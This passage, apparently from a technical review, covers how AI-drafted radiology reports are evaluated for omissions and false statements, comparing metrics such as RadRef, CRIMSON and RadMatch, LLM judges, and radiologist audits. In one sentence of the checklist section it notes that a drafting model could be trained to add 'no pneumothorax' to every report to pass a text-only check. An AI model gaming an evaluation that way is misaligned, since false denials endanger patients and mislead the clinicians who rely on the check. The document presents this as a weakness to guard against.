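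AI models that check reports also disagree about how to treat a finding that isn't mentioned. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, gave eight checking models an AI-written checklist of what an X-ray showed and a sentence denying a finding, such as "no pleural effusion". The models did not see the image. When the checklist didn't mention the finding and the denial was correct according to the study's labels, one model accepted it 1 percent of the time and another 97 percent. The researchers then filled in every blank as "absent". Seven of the eight models accepted at least 97 percent of the correct denials, but they also accepted at least 90 percent of the denials that contradicted the labels. Treating unmentioned findings as absent can therefore let false denials through as well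 as omissions.

A modest remedy is to name the measurement accurately. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) replaces "hallucination", as a name for mismatches between labels taken from two reports, with "automated report-label discordance", which doesn't imply that anyone looked at the image.

Omissions shared by the draft and the reference are harder to deal with because they produce no mismatch, so having experts review only the disagreements does not help. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software for detecting clots in the lungs, counted a scan as negative whenever the report and the software were both negative. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three AI products read 3,902 head CT scans for bleeding. Experts confirmed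 176 bleeds, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one product had flagged. With only the two radiologists, those eight scans would have passed as agreed negatives. The experts did not review the 3,517 scans that all five had read as negative.

### RadRef: scoring a draft without a reference report

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, replace the reference report with an account of the image that AI models produce. Their metric needs only the X-ray, the draft and the indication, so a hospital could compute it as soon as the draft exists. It works in three steps:

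1. For each of 69 findings, the model MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions: whether the finding is present, and whether the chest is free of it. Combining the answers offsets any tendency to say yes to everything. Another model, RadVLM-7B, describes the image five times without a prompt about any particular finding. The two sources give a probability $p$ that the finding is present. If four of the five descriptions mention an effusion, for example, $p$ cannot be lower than 0.8.
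2. A language model sorts the draft's content, recording whether the draft asserts, denies or does not mention each finding.
3. Each finding gets a score:

$$s=\begin{cases}p-\tfrac34 & \text{if the draft asserts it}\\[2pt] \tfrac14-p & \text{if the draft denies it}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if the draft does not mention it}\end{cases}$$

RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the indication and to those with a clear-cut $p$. It then adds up the scores and divides the sum by the highest total possible for that X-ray.

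In one of the test cases, $p$ for a pleural effusion was 0.80. The radiologist's report asserted the effusion and earned 0.05 before weighting. The draft, from the model MAIRA-2, omitted it and earned 0. A denial would have received a penalty of 0.55. A draft that omits a finding therefore loses only the credit it could have earned, and when $p$ is between 0.25 and 0.75 there is none to earn. If the image model gives a real pneumothorax a probability of 0.7, a draft can omit it without lowering its score.

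A separate count, RadRef-FF, covers false findings. It is the number of assertions for which $p$ is below 0.25.

To test the metric, two radiologists annotated 200 reports from 100 chest X-ray studies. Each study had the original radiologist's report and one AI draft. MAIRA-2 wrote 50 of the drafts and LLaVA-Rad wrote the other 50. The annotators saw the two reports in random order, without labels, and did not see RadRef's scores.

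In the first comparison, RadRef and the readers each judged which of the two reports on each X-ray had fewer omissions. RadRef's ranking agreed with the readers' average at 0.295 (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.47), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The readers agreed with each other at 0.386 (0.20 to 0.55). For false findings, RadRef-FF scored 0.29, compared with 0.15 for counting a report's assertions.

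The second comparison used only the 100 AI drafts. It measured how often the metric put two drafts in the same order as a reader did, with 50 percent expected by chance.

| | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef (RadRef-FF for false findings) | 64.1% | 53.0% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| The other radiologist | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

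On omissions, RadRef matched reader 1 about as well as a second radiologist did, but matched reader 2 hardly better than chance. On false findings, the pattern reversed. CRIMSON, a metric that needs a reference report, unlike RadRef, did much better than RadRef on false findings (matching reader 1 at 75.8 percent and reader 2 at 76.0 percent) but slightly worse on omissions (63.1 and 49.2 percent). For the total number of errors, the reliability of a single reader was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

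The readers' categories also differ from the codes in the previous section. Readers were instructed to log a wrong side, severity or position as an omission. If a report described an abnormal structure as normal, they were to log a false finding. RadRef does not score side or severity, so some of the "omissions" it failed to match may have been wrong descriptions.

Two other results are reasons not to use RadRef to pass or fail a single draft. In a larger set of 500 studies, 23.4 percent of radiologists' own reports scored lower than a blank page would. On the ReXVal dataset, replacing the list of 69 findings with 62 terms from another medical vocabulary cut agreement on omissions from 70.2 to 55.7 percent. RadRef can detect when a finding is missing from both the draft and the reference, which no comparison of texts can do, but only if its image models pick up the finding. If those models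 were trained on the same archives as the drafting model, they may well miss the same findings.

### Estimating the omissions nobody saw

Epidemiologists use the overlap between two incomplete disease registries to estimate how many cases appear in neither. This method, called capture–recapture, can also be used to estimate omissions from reports.

Suppose two radiologists check the same batch of AI drafts against the X-rays, working separately. Reader A logs 40 omissions and reader B logs 30, with 12 in common. B therefore found 12 of A's 40, or 30 percent. If B finds 30 percent of omissions in general, B's 30 are 30 percent of the total, and the total is 100:

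$$\hat N=\frac{40\times 30}{12}=100$$

Together the readers logged $40+30-12=58$ different omissions, so both missed an estimated 42. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here it gives about 97 omissions in total, 39 of them unseen. The small overlap of 12 makes this total uncertain, and its usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly 65 to 129.

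The estimate depends on several assumptions. *Underreporting of Human Alveolar Echinococcosis, Germany* lists correct diagnoses, an equal chance of detection for every case, a closed population and, with only two sources, independence between them. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* adds that both sources must use the same case definition and that the matches must be true duplicates. For drafts, a closed population is easy to arrange because both readers get the same batch, but the other assumptions are harder to meet.

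Independence fails if B can see A's marks, as in the lung screening trial. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimated total would drop to 60, even though neither reader had become more thorough. Equal chances of detection are unrealistic because a large effusion is easier to spot than a faint nodule. If the batch contained another 60 omissions too subtle for either reader to find, the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 160. Matching also requires judgement. If A writes "left basal opacity" and B writes "left lower lobe atelectasis", someone has to decide whether these are one omission or two. Counting two of the 12 matches as separate omissions would raise the estimate to 120.

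The requirement that every logged error be real causes the most trouble, because radiologists often disagree about what counts as an error, as they also did in the MAIRA-X study of AI drafts. Disputed entries tend to appear in only one log, and the number of unseen omissions is very sensitive to those:

$$\text{unseen}=\frac{(40-12)\times(30-12)}{12}=\frac{28\times 18}{12}=42$$

Suppose A logged 10 healed rib fractures that the hospital's radiologists would normally leave out, and B logged 6 trivial scars. Without them, the logs contain 30 and 24 omissions, still with 12 in common. The estimated total falls to 60 and the estimated number of unseen omissions falls from 42 to 18, so more than half of the unseen omissions resulted from the two readers using different definitions.

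Before they start, the readers should therefore agree on which findings belong in a report. Once both logs are closed, a third radiologist can review the entries that appear in only one of them. If the readers discussed cases before then, they would agree more, but their logs would no longer be independent.

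## Counting omissions and misstatements by software

Developers who test thousands of drafts cannot have a radiologist log the errors in each one, so they use software to compare the drafts with reference reports. Any gaps in the reference reports affect the results, but some of the software can count omissions and misstatements separately.

### Why word overlap fails

The oldest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE-L, count the words and phrases that two texts share. Suppose the reference report reads "Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal." A draft that only changes "Small" to "No" keeps eight of the nine words, so it scores well despite the dangerous error of denying the pneumothorax. A correct draft that reads "Slight collapse of the right lung. No fluid. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged" scores poorly because it shares only "right" and "no" with the reference.

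Word-overlap metrics also give high scores to stock phrases. Corbière and colleagues scored 11 drafting models and a template report for a normal scan on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The template got the highest score, 0.448, on the word-overlap metric ROUGE-L. NV-Reason-CT, the model with the fewest clinically significant errors, scored 0.250 and ranked seventh among the models.

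### GREEN, RadFact and CRIMSON

Newer metrics use a language model to compare the meaning of the two reports. In *GREEN* (2024), the model reads them side by side, lists the findings they share and counts errors in the same six categories as ReXVal, with separate counts for significant and insignificant errors. If $m$ is the number of matched findings and $e$ is the number of significant errors across all six categories, then

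$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{m}{m+e}$$

The score is 0 if no findings match.

Suppose a reference report contains six important findings. One draft omits two of them and makes no other errors, so its GREEN score is $4/(4+2)=0.67$. Another draft includes all six but invents three more, so its score is also $6/(6+3)=0.67$. The difference between the drafts appears only in the counts behind the scores, and those counts, like ReXVal, have no category for a denied finding.

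*MAIRA-2* (2024) introduced a drafting model of the same name and RadFact, a method that gives each draft two scores. RadFact splits the draft and the reference report into phrases that each contain one finding. A language model then checks whether the reference supports each phrase in the draft, for one score, and whether the draft supports each phrase in the reference, for the other. Both checks test entailment, meaning whether one text must be true if the other is.

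$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{draft phrases the reference supports}}{\text{all draft phrases}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{reference phrases the draft supports}}{\text{all reference phrases}}$$

Under RadFact, the draft with two omissions has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 67 percent, while the draft with three inventions has a precision of 67 percent and a recall of 100 percent. A false negation lowers both scores, because the reference does not support "no pneumothorax" and the draft does not support "small pneumothorax". A finding on the wrong side also lowers both. Low recall therefore doesn't prove that a draft omitted a finding. RadFact also weights every phrase equally, so missing a pneumothorax lowers recall no more than missing a remark about a normal heart.

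CRIMSON was designed to fix the weighting problem. Baharoon and colleagues give each abnormal finding a weight $w$ of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it needs action but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action but is worth recording, and 0 if it is benign or expected at the patient's age. A matched finding earns its full weight unless the draft gets an important detail wrong, such as the side. Each such error adds 0.5 to a penalty $a$. The total credit $C$ and the score $S$ are

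$$C=\sum_{\text{matched}} w\cdot\frac{w}{w+a},\qquad S=\frac{C-E}{W}$$

where $E$ is the total weight of the false findings and $W$ is the total weight of the findings in the reference. If $E$ is larger than $C$, the score becomes $-(E-C)/(1+E-C)$, which never falls below −1. A correct normal report for a normal X-ray scores 1.

In an invented example, a reference report lists a tension pneumothorax (weight 1), a moderate pleural effusion (0.5) and a nodule (0.5), so $W=2$.

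| Draft | $C$ | $E$ | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the nodule | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Leaves out the pneumothorax | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Denies the pneumothorax | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Puts the effusion on the wrong side | 1.75 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Includes all three and invents an urgent finding | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Includes only the effusion and invents an urgent finding | 0.5 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Normal template | 0 | 0 | 0 |

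Baharoon and colleagues gave the normal template a score of zero. They reason that a radiologist without a draft would start from such a template and add the abnormalities, so a draft with a negative score probably takes more work to correct than the template takes to fill in.

The table also shows two limits. While the score is above zero, omitting an urgent finding lowers it by the same amount as inventing one. CRIMSON also discards normal statements before comparing the reports, so it scores a draft that denies a pneumothorax the same as one that never mentions it.

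Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on 30 cases in which three radiologists had agreed how to rank alternative drafts. CRIMSON matched the radiologists' ranking on all 30, GREEN on 10, and no other metric on more than 8. But the same team wrote both the cases and the metric, and many of the cases test things CRIMSON was built to handle, such as the patient's age.

Others have found a different order for the three metrics. Researchers usually measure agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares how the metric and the radiologists rank each pair of drafts. A $\tau$ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Bologna and colleagues ran all three metrics with the same language model on a dataset covering nine types of imaging. GREEN reached 0.42, RadFact 0.31 and CRIMSON 0.22. CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays, which may explain part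 of its poor result, but it also came last of the three on the chest X-rays in RadEval.

### RadMatch step by step

Earlier sections used RadMatch's rules for deciding what counts as an error. The software applies them in four steps:

1. **Extract the findings.** A language model reads each report separately and splits it into findings. For each finding it records whether it is normal or abnormal, the side, any change since an earlier examination, any measurements, and one of the four tiers of significance. It takes the indication into account when choosing the tier.
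2. **Match them.** The language model groups findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, whatever the wording. A group can be uneven, so "bilateral pleural effusions" in the reference can match separate right and left effusions in the draft. The software checks that every finding is either in a group or on a list of unmatched findings, and repeats the step if one has gone missing.
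3. **Grade the attributes.** RadMatch compares matched findings on ten attributes: status (normal or abnormal), location, side, extent, grade, appearance, diagnosis, certainty, change over time and measurement. Fixed rules compare status and side. The language model grades descriptive attributes such as appearance, and rules and model share the work on measurements and change over time. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management.
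4. **Assign a verdict and a tier.** A match is correct, partial (minor differences only) or incorrect (a major difference). An unmatched reference finding is missing, and an unmatched draft finding is unsupported. Each error takes the highest tier among the findings involved. This matters for denials, since "no pulmonary oedema" may be a routine statement in itself, but not when the patient has pulmonary oedema.

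The main result is the number of errors in the top three tiers, which RadMatch calls significant errors. Corbière and colleagues illustrate this count with a CT scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism. The last column of the table adds the codes from the five questions, assuming the reference is right about the image.

| Reference report | Draft | RadMatch verdict | Tier | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
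| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing | Critical | Omission |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Incorrect | Urgent | False negation |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported | Urgent | Fabricated finding |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partial | Notable | Wrong description |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct | Notable | No error |
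| Stable wear in the thoracic spine | Worsening wear | Incorrect | Routine | Wrong description |

RadMatch counts two missed findings and one unsupported finding as significant errors. The misstated size of the right effusion is too minor to count, and the error about the spine is in the routine tier.

However, the draft omits only one of the two "missed" findings, the embolism. It contains a false statement about the other, the oedema. Under the five questions, the three significant errors are one omission and two misstatements. Reading RadMatch's missed count as a count of omissions would therefore give two omissions instead of one. The individual verdicts avoid this problem because RadMatch stores "missing" and "incorrect" separately.

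Precision and recall for significant findings can be calculated from the same records. The draft conveys two of the four significant findings in the reference, the effusions and the enlarged heart, so recall is 50 percent. Three of the draft's four significant findings have a match without a major error, so precision is 75 percent.

### How well RadMatch agrees with radiologists

Corbière and colleagues compared the metrics with radiologists' error counts on four datasets. Three contain chest X-ray reports, and the fourth, MetricEval-BodyCT, contains the CT reports described earlier, which have deliberately inserted errors. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$.

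| Dataset and errors counted | RadMatch | CRIMSON | RadFact | GREEN | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all errors | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| RadEvalExpert, significant errors | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 | Not given |
| RadPref, significant errors | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

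RadMatch leads on all four, but ReXVal is an easy test. Counting the words in each draft gave a $\tau$ of 0.59 there, about the same as RadFact. On the CT reports, where the drafts of each scan were similar in length, the word count gave 0.02. Part of RadMatch's lead on RadEvalExpert comes from telling difficult X-rays from easy ones. When Corbière and colleagues compared only drafts of the same X-ray, its advantage over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

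The agreement does not seem to come from splitting the reports into findings, because a single request to the same language model for the number of significant errors did about as well, with 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.42 for significant errors on the CT reports. It also tracked the total number of errors on the CT reports better than RadMatch did, at 0.66 against 0.53. The advantage of RadMatch is that a developer can look up which findings produced a count.

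Agreement on total errors is also weak evidence of agreement on omissions. On the CT reports, the radiologists agreed with each other on the number of missed findings at 0.66. RadMatch's overall error count tracked that number at only 0.08, and the best metric, RadFact, at 0.18. For invented findings, RadMatch reached 0.63. This comparison puts the metrics at a disadvantage because it sets an overall score against one type of error, and omissions made up only 9 percent of the errors logged. Even so, a high $\tau$ on this dataset is mostly evidence that a metric detects additions. On ReXVal, by contrast, RadMatch's missed count alone reached 0.73 and its unsupported count alone 0.50.

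Three radiologists also audited RadMatch's individual decisions on 60 pairs of reports, 48 from CT and 12 from chest X-rays. Each radiologist reviewed 20 pairs, and together they confirmed or corrected 1,091 decisions. They confirmed 98.5 percent of the matching decisions, 99.4 percent of the decisions that something was not an error, and 93.6 percent of the errors RadMatch identified.

The radiologists agreed less with the severity ratings. Of 100 errors that RadMatch called significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and decided that 4 were not errors. They upgraded only 10 from insignificant to significant. RadMatch therefore tends to exaggerate how serious errors are. The real agreement may also be lower than these figures, because the radiologists saw each of RadMatch's decisions before judging it, which could have caused automation bias.

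The choice of language model also changes the counts. On RadEvalExpert, the models that agreed about equally well with radiologists counted between 2.16 and 2.63 significant errors per report. If a hospital switched the model inside RadMatch, its measured error rate could change by about a fifth with no change in the drafts.

### Drafting models against a normal template

Corbière and colleagues then used RadMatch to compare 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with a normal template on seven public datasets. For chest X-rays, the template was the normal findings section that appeared most often, word for word, in each training archive. They built the CT templates similarly, from common normal reports or sentences.

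The table shows significant errors per report for the template and the best model on four of the datasets. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays from emergency and hospital patients.

| Dataset | Draft | Missed or denied | Unsupported or misstated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CT-RATE, chest CT | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
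| CT-RATE, chest CT | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| Merlin-CT, abdominal CT | Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| Merlin-CT, abdominal CT | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| AMOS-MM, abdominal CT | Normal template | 2.41 | 0.00 | 2.41 |
| AMOS-MM, abdominal CT | NV-Reason-CT | 2.24 | 0.55 | 2.79 |

Nearly all of the template's errors are missed findings. A model beats it only if it recovers more of these than it adds unsupported findings. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 3B recovers about one missed finding per report and adds about 0.6 unsupported ones. On Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT recovers 1.27 and adds 1.31, so it does about as well as the template.

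Most models did worse than the template. Three of the ten X-ray models beat it on MIMIC-CXR, and only 6 of 30 runs beat it across the three X-ray datasets (a run is one model tested on one dataset). Of the 41 CT runs, 38 were statistically worse than the template, one was level, and two, both on CT-RATE, were better.

The models evidently reported some of the unsupported findings regardless of what the scan showed. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57 percent of the CT-RATE scans whose reference report mentioned it and in 49 percent of those whose reference report did not. The model Merlin reported that the uterus had been removed in 86 percent of the Merlin-CT scans whose reference report described a prostate.

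This comparison treats a missed finding and an unsupported one as equally bad. That is debatable, because a radiologist has to do more work to check for a missed finding. Corbière and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with lighter penalties for unsupported findings. Of the 41 CT runs, 7 beat the template when two unsupported findings counted as much as one missed finding, and 13 did when four unsupported findings counted as much as one missed finding. The template thus kept its advantage in most runs, even with a strong preference for sensitivity.

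Another objection is that some unsupported findings may be real ones that the reference omitted. To match the template, the best run on AMOS-MM would need 69 percent of its unsupported findings not to count as errors. If they were real findings, about half as many would be enough, because the template would then have missed them too. On Merlin-CT, where the run and the template are tied, the figure is only 3 percent rather than 69, so either could easily come out ahead.

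The "missed or denied" column counts silence and denial together. NV-Reason-CT made about 2,000 such errors across the 1,549 CT-RATE scans. Its most common major error in matched findings, with 1,490 cases, was a reversed status, where one report affirms a finding and the other denies it. The two figures do not cover exactly the same findings, because some reversals concern routine findings and others are false alarms, but a large share of the apparent omissions could be false denials.

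RadMatch can also show omissions within a finding. On Merlin-CT, NV-Reason-CT matched 1,852 findings that had a size in the reference, but it gave a size for only 13 of them. A draft that mentions a nodule without its size gets credit for detection, but the clinician may not be able to decide on follow-up.

None of these models is one of the commercial products described in the first section, so the results do not show how those products would perform. Nobody measured how long the drafts took to correct, either. A draft with two errors could take longer to fix than a template with three if its errors are harder to find.

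### Why automatic judges overlook absences

A language model that evaluates another model's text is called a judge. The usual method is to give the judge the source and the text and ask whether anything is wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for clinical notes that AI scribes write from conversations between doctors and patients.

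The researchers built pairs of notes from consultations with known transcripts. One note in each pair was complete according to a checked list of facts from the transcript, and the other was a copy with a single error. Among the pairs used for evaluation, 293 copies lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one. The judge scored each note separately against the transcript. The researchers calculated how often the flawed note got the lower score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

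They tried eight versions of the judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether the note was complete. Some returned yes or no, while others returned a score from 0 to 10. Some produced one answer and others produced eight.

| Type of error | Range across the eight judges |
|---|---|
| Added or altered fact | 0.79–0.94 |
| Omitted fact | 0.50–0.63 |

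In practice, a judge is given one note and has no clean copy to compare it with. The judge that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others flagged over 40 percent of the notes with omissions but also 32 percent of the complete notes. When the researchers repeated two of the designs with a model from another developer, one detected omissions in single notes better than chance, but both were still far better at detecting additions.

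Fox and colleagues' explanation is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. If a note contains an invented allergy, the judge can look for that allergy in the transcript. If the note lacks a real allergy, nothing in it prompts the judge to look for one. The explanation draws on *AbsenceBench* (2025), which gave language models both an original document and an edited copy. The models scored 86 to 99.5 percent at finding insertions, depending on the type of document, but their scores for deletions were 56.9 percent lower on average. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovered much of the loss. *AbsenceBench* attributes the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each part of its input to the others, because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Placeholders can't help with checking a draft, since whoever inserted them would already need to know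 what was missing.

Software judges of radiology reports show a milder version of the same weakness. Bologna and colleagues had a language model insert one to three false findings into radiology reports, or remove one to three real ones, and asked the judges to count the errors with the original report in view. The judges' counts correlated with the number of false findings at a $\tau$ of 0.87 to 0.91, but with the number of missing findings at only 0.74 to 0.75. When more than one finding was missing, the judges undercounted. The gap may be smaller here because the original report lists what the altered report should contain.

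Most of the obvious remedies failed in the study of clinical notes. Asking about completeness, changing the answer format, taking several votes and having software rewrite the prompt mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. What helped was to turn the question "is anything missing?" into many smaller ones. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways:

- In a multi-step pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent. It flagged 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of complete notes.
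- In a single long prompt, one model lists the facts, checks each one and gives an overall score, with extra computing time to reason. This version flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of complete notes.

Both still missed most of the omissions but were a clear improvement. Further tests suggest that the list of facts accounts for some of the gain and answering item by item for most of it. On a smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised the result by 0.06, to 0.63. Asking for a separate present-or-absent answer for each item on a similar list raised it by another 0.16, to 0.79.

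Averaging the software's answers can hide a serious omission. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. One missing allergy barely changes an average over about 38 facts, so the pipeline flags any missing critical fact instead. Any single score for a long CT report has the same problem.

The pipeline's measure of how many facts a note contained scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, since an invented fact does not remove anything from the list. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a separate check for misstatements. The pipeline also caught none of the 57 cases in which a fact had disappeared from its proper place but was repeated elsewhere in the note, and the long prompt caught only 4.

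The thresholds did not carry over to real notes either. Among notes from commercial scribes in which an earlier audit had found no error, the pipeline flagged 22.4 percent and the long prompt flagged 44.2 percent. Some of these notes may have had omissions that the audit did not count. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which reports that audit, shows that the number of suspected errors accepted as real depends heavily on the standard used. With the same evidence, the same reviewing model accepted 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. The paper also cites a test by the UK medicines regulator in which a judge of radiology impressions confused omissions with unsupported statements, although radiologists treated them as distinct.

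### A checklist in place of a transcript

The finding that judges need something specific to check probably applies to imaging too. When a reference report exists, RadFact and RadMatch go through its findings one at a time. But a new draft has no reference report, and a scan has no transcript from which to list the facts. Listing them requires reading the scan, which the drafting model may have failed to do correctly. RadRef uses other image models for this, but they may miss the same things.

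An organ-by-organ checklist is a more limited substitute. It lists what a report on this kind of examination should address, not what this patient's image shows. For each item, software records whether the draft affirms, denies or doesn't mention the finding. Fox and colleagues' results suggest that the items should be concrete. A judge that rated broad qualities of the note scored only 0.57 on omissions, so "Is there a statement about pneumothorax?" is likely to work better than "Is the description of the pleura complete?"

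For the man with the small right pneumothorax in the first section, Model A drafted "No pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No rib fracture." Suppose Model C's draft is the same except that it begins with "No pneumothorax".

| Region | Item | Model A's draft | Model C's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural space | Pneumothorax | Not mentioned | Denied |
| Pleural space | Effusion | Denied | Denied |
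| Lungs | Consolidation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Heart | Enlargement | Denied | Denied |
| Bones | Rib fracture | Denied | Denied |

Without using the image, the checklist detects that Model A's draft doesn't mention the pneumothorax. It also flags the lungs in both drafts, though they may be normal. The software should therefore not fill in a blank as "absent", which let false denials through in the earlier experiment with checking models. Instead, a radiologist can check that part of the image, or a separate image model can answer a direct question about it.

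Model C's draft passes the check for pneumothorax, even though its error is arguably worse than an omission. A template for a normal report would also pass if it mentioned every item. A checklist applied only to the text detects only omissions, and a developer could satisfy it by training a model to add "no pneumothorax" to every report. To catch false negations, the hospital would have to check the image for the most dangerous items, whatever the draft said.

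A longer checklist can catch more omissions, but it can also flag more complete reports. In the study of clinical notes, one method checked about 62 facts and flagged a note if any was not fully covered. It flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. When Fox and colleagues extended their pipeline's rule from critical facts to less important ones, it caught 59 percent of the notes with omissions but also flagged 35.7 percent of the complete ones. Radiologists customarily leave out many normal findings, so a long checklist would probably flag most good drafts too. Choosing a few items based on the indication makes more sense, such as pneumothorax for sudden chest pain and pulmonary embolism for a suspected clot.

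The software could also run the list separately on the findings section and the impression. Fox and colleagues propose a similar but untested check for facts that appear in only one section of a note. In a radiology report, this check would detect a pneumothorax that appears in the findings but not in the impression. It would not detect the omission of a second nodule from a draft that mentions only the first, because the item "nodule" would already have an answer.

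## Error rates found when radiologists reviewed AI drafts

A radiologist can check a draft against the image, while software can only compare it with a list that someone else has made. Several research groups have had radiologists check both AI drafts and the original reports on the same images. Radiologists make errors too, so an AI error rate means little without theirs for comparison.

### MAIRA-X at the Mayo Clinic

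Few of these studies count omissions separately. One that does is *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, in which researchers at Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic tested MAIRA-X, a drafting model they had trained on about 2.4 million chest X-ray studies from Mayo's archives. They tested it on 600 X-ray studies, half of which matched the mix of patients they expected in practice. For the other half, they chose only studies that showed at least one line or tube, such as a central venous catheter, because lines and tubes are laborious to report and easy to get wrong.

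Nine radiologists with varying experience took part, and three of them reviewed each study. They saw the image, the AI draft and the original report, but weren't told which report was which. They corrected anything they thought was wrong, except style. The researchers dropped 39 studies with a missing or invalid review, which left 561 studies and 1,683 reviews of each kind of report.

| | AI drafts | Original reports |
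|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% (11.0–14.2) | 8.0% (6.7–9.3) |
| At least one "sentence error" | 12.3% (10.8–14.0) | 11.0% (9.5–12.4) |
| No changes needed | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Errors of any kind per report | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. A critical error is one that might affect the patient's care or that the radiologist would need to tell the clinician about. The difference in critical errors is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

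The AI drafts were about as likely to contain an omission as a sentence error, but the model did worse than the radiologists mainly on omissions. Its omission rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than theirs, while its sentence error rate was only 1.3 points higher, with widely overlapping intervals.

An omission here is a whole missing sentence, with one sentence counted per finding. A sentence error is anything a reviewer can fix by editing an existing sentence, including invented findings, false negations, wrong causes, and missing details such as location or severity. The 12.3 percent therefore includes missing details as well as misstatements, and only some of those misstatements are fabricated findings. In one published example, the report described where the tip of a central line lay, and the reviewer added that the tip was looped back on itself and needed repositioning. The researchers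 classified this as a critical sentence error. Under the five questions it would probably be an omission, since the reviewer didn't change the existing text.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. At least two of the three agreed on only 20.0 percent of the corrections to AI drafts and 14.6 percent of those to original reports. These figures overstate agreement, because two reviewers counted as agreeing if each flagged an omission in the same report, even if the omissions were different. For one imaging study, the first reviewer corrected a minor sentence error, the second flagged a critical omission and the third changed nothing. Residents tended to rate more errors as significant than senior radiologists did.

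Because of this, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case that anyone had flagged as critical and settled each by majority. The share of reports with a critical error fell to 3.1 percent for AI drafts and 1.2 percent for originals. The absolute gap hardly changed, but the ratio of the AI rate to the radiologists' rate rose from about 1.5 to about 2.5, because the senior radiologists upheld a larger share of the critical flags on AI drafts than on originals. The re-review covered only flagged cases, so it couldn't catch a critical error, such as an overlooked pneumothorax, that all three of the first reviewers had missed.

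### Five models in an emergency department

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, a South Korean study, used CT to check what the X-rays should have shown. It included 478 adults who came to an emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. Five models each drafted a report per patient from a single frontal X-ray, without the patient's history or earlier images. Three thoracic radiologists each rated all five drafts and the original report for every patient, in random order and without knowing the source, which gave 1,434 ratings per source.

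One of their scales was RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale. A score of 2b means an understandable miss that probably matters clinically, and 3b means an unacceptable one. The figures in the table are percentages, except in the last row.

| | Radiologists | AIRead | Lingshu | MAIRA-2 | MedGemma | MedVersa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADPEER 3b | 13.9 | 5.3 | 43.0 | 24.5 | 16.8 | 25.9 |
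| RADPEER 2b or 3b | 30.3 | 20.3 | 57.1 | 36.8 | 27.9 | 38.4 |
| Acceptable with minor edits at most | 74.3 | 84.5 | 41.1 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 63.7 |
| Contains a hallucination | 0.1 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Median length in words | 5 | 10 | 32 | 19 | 275 | 46 |

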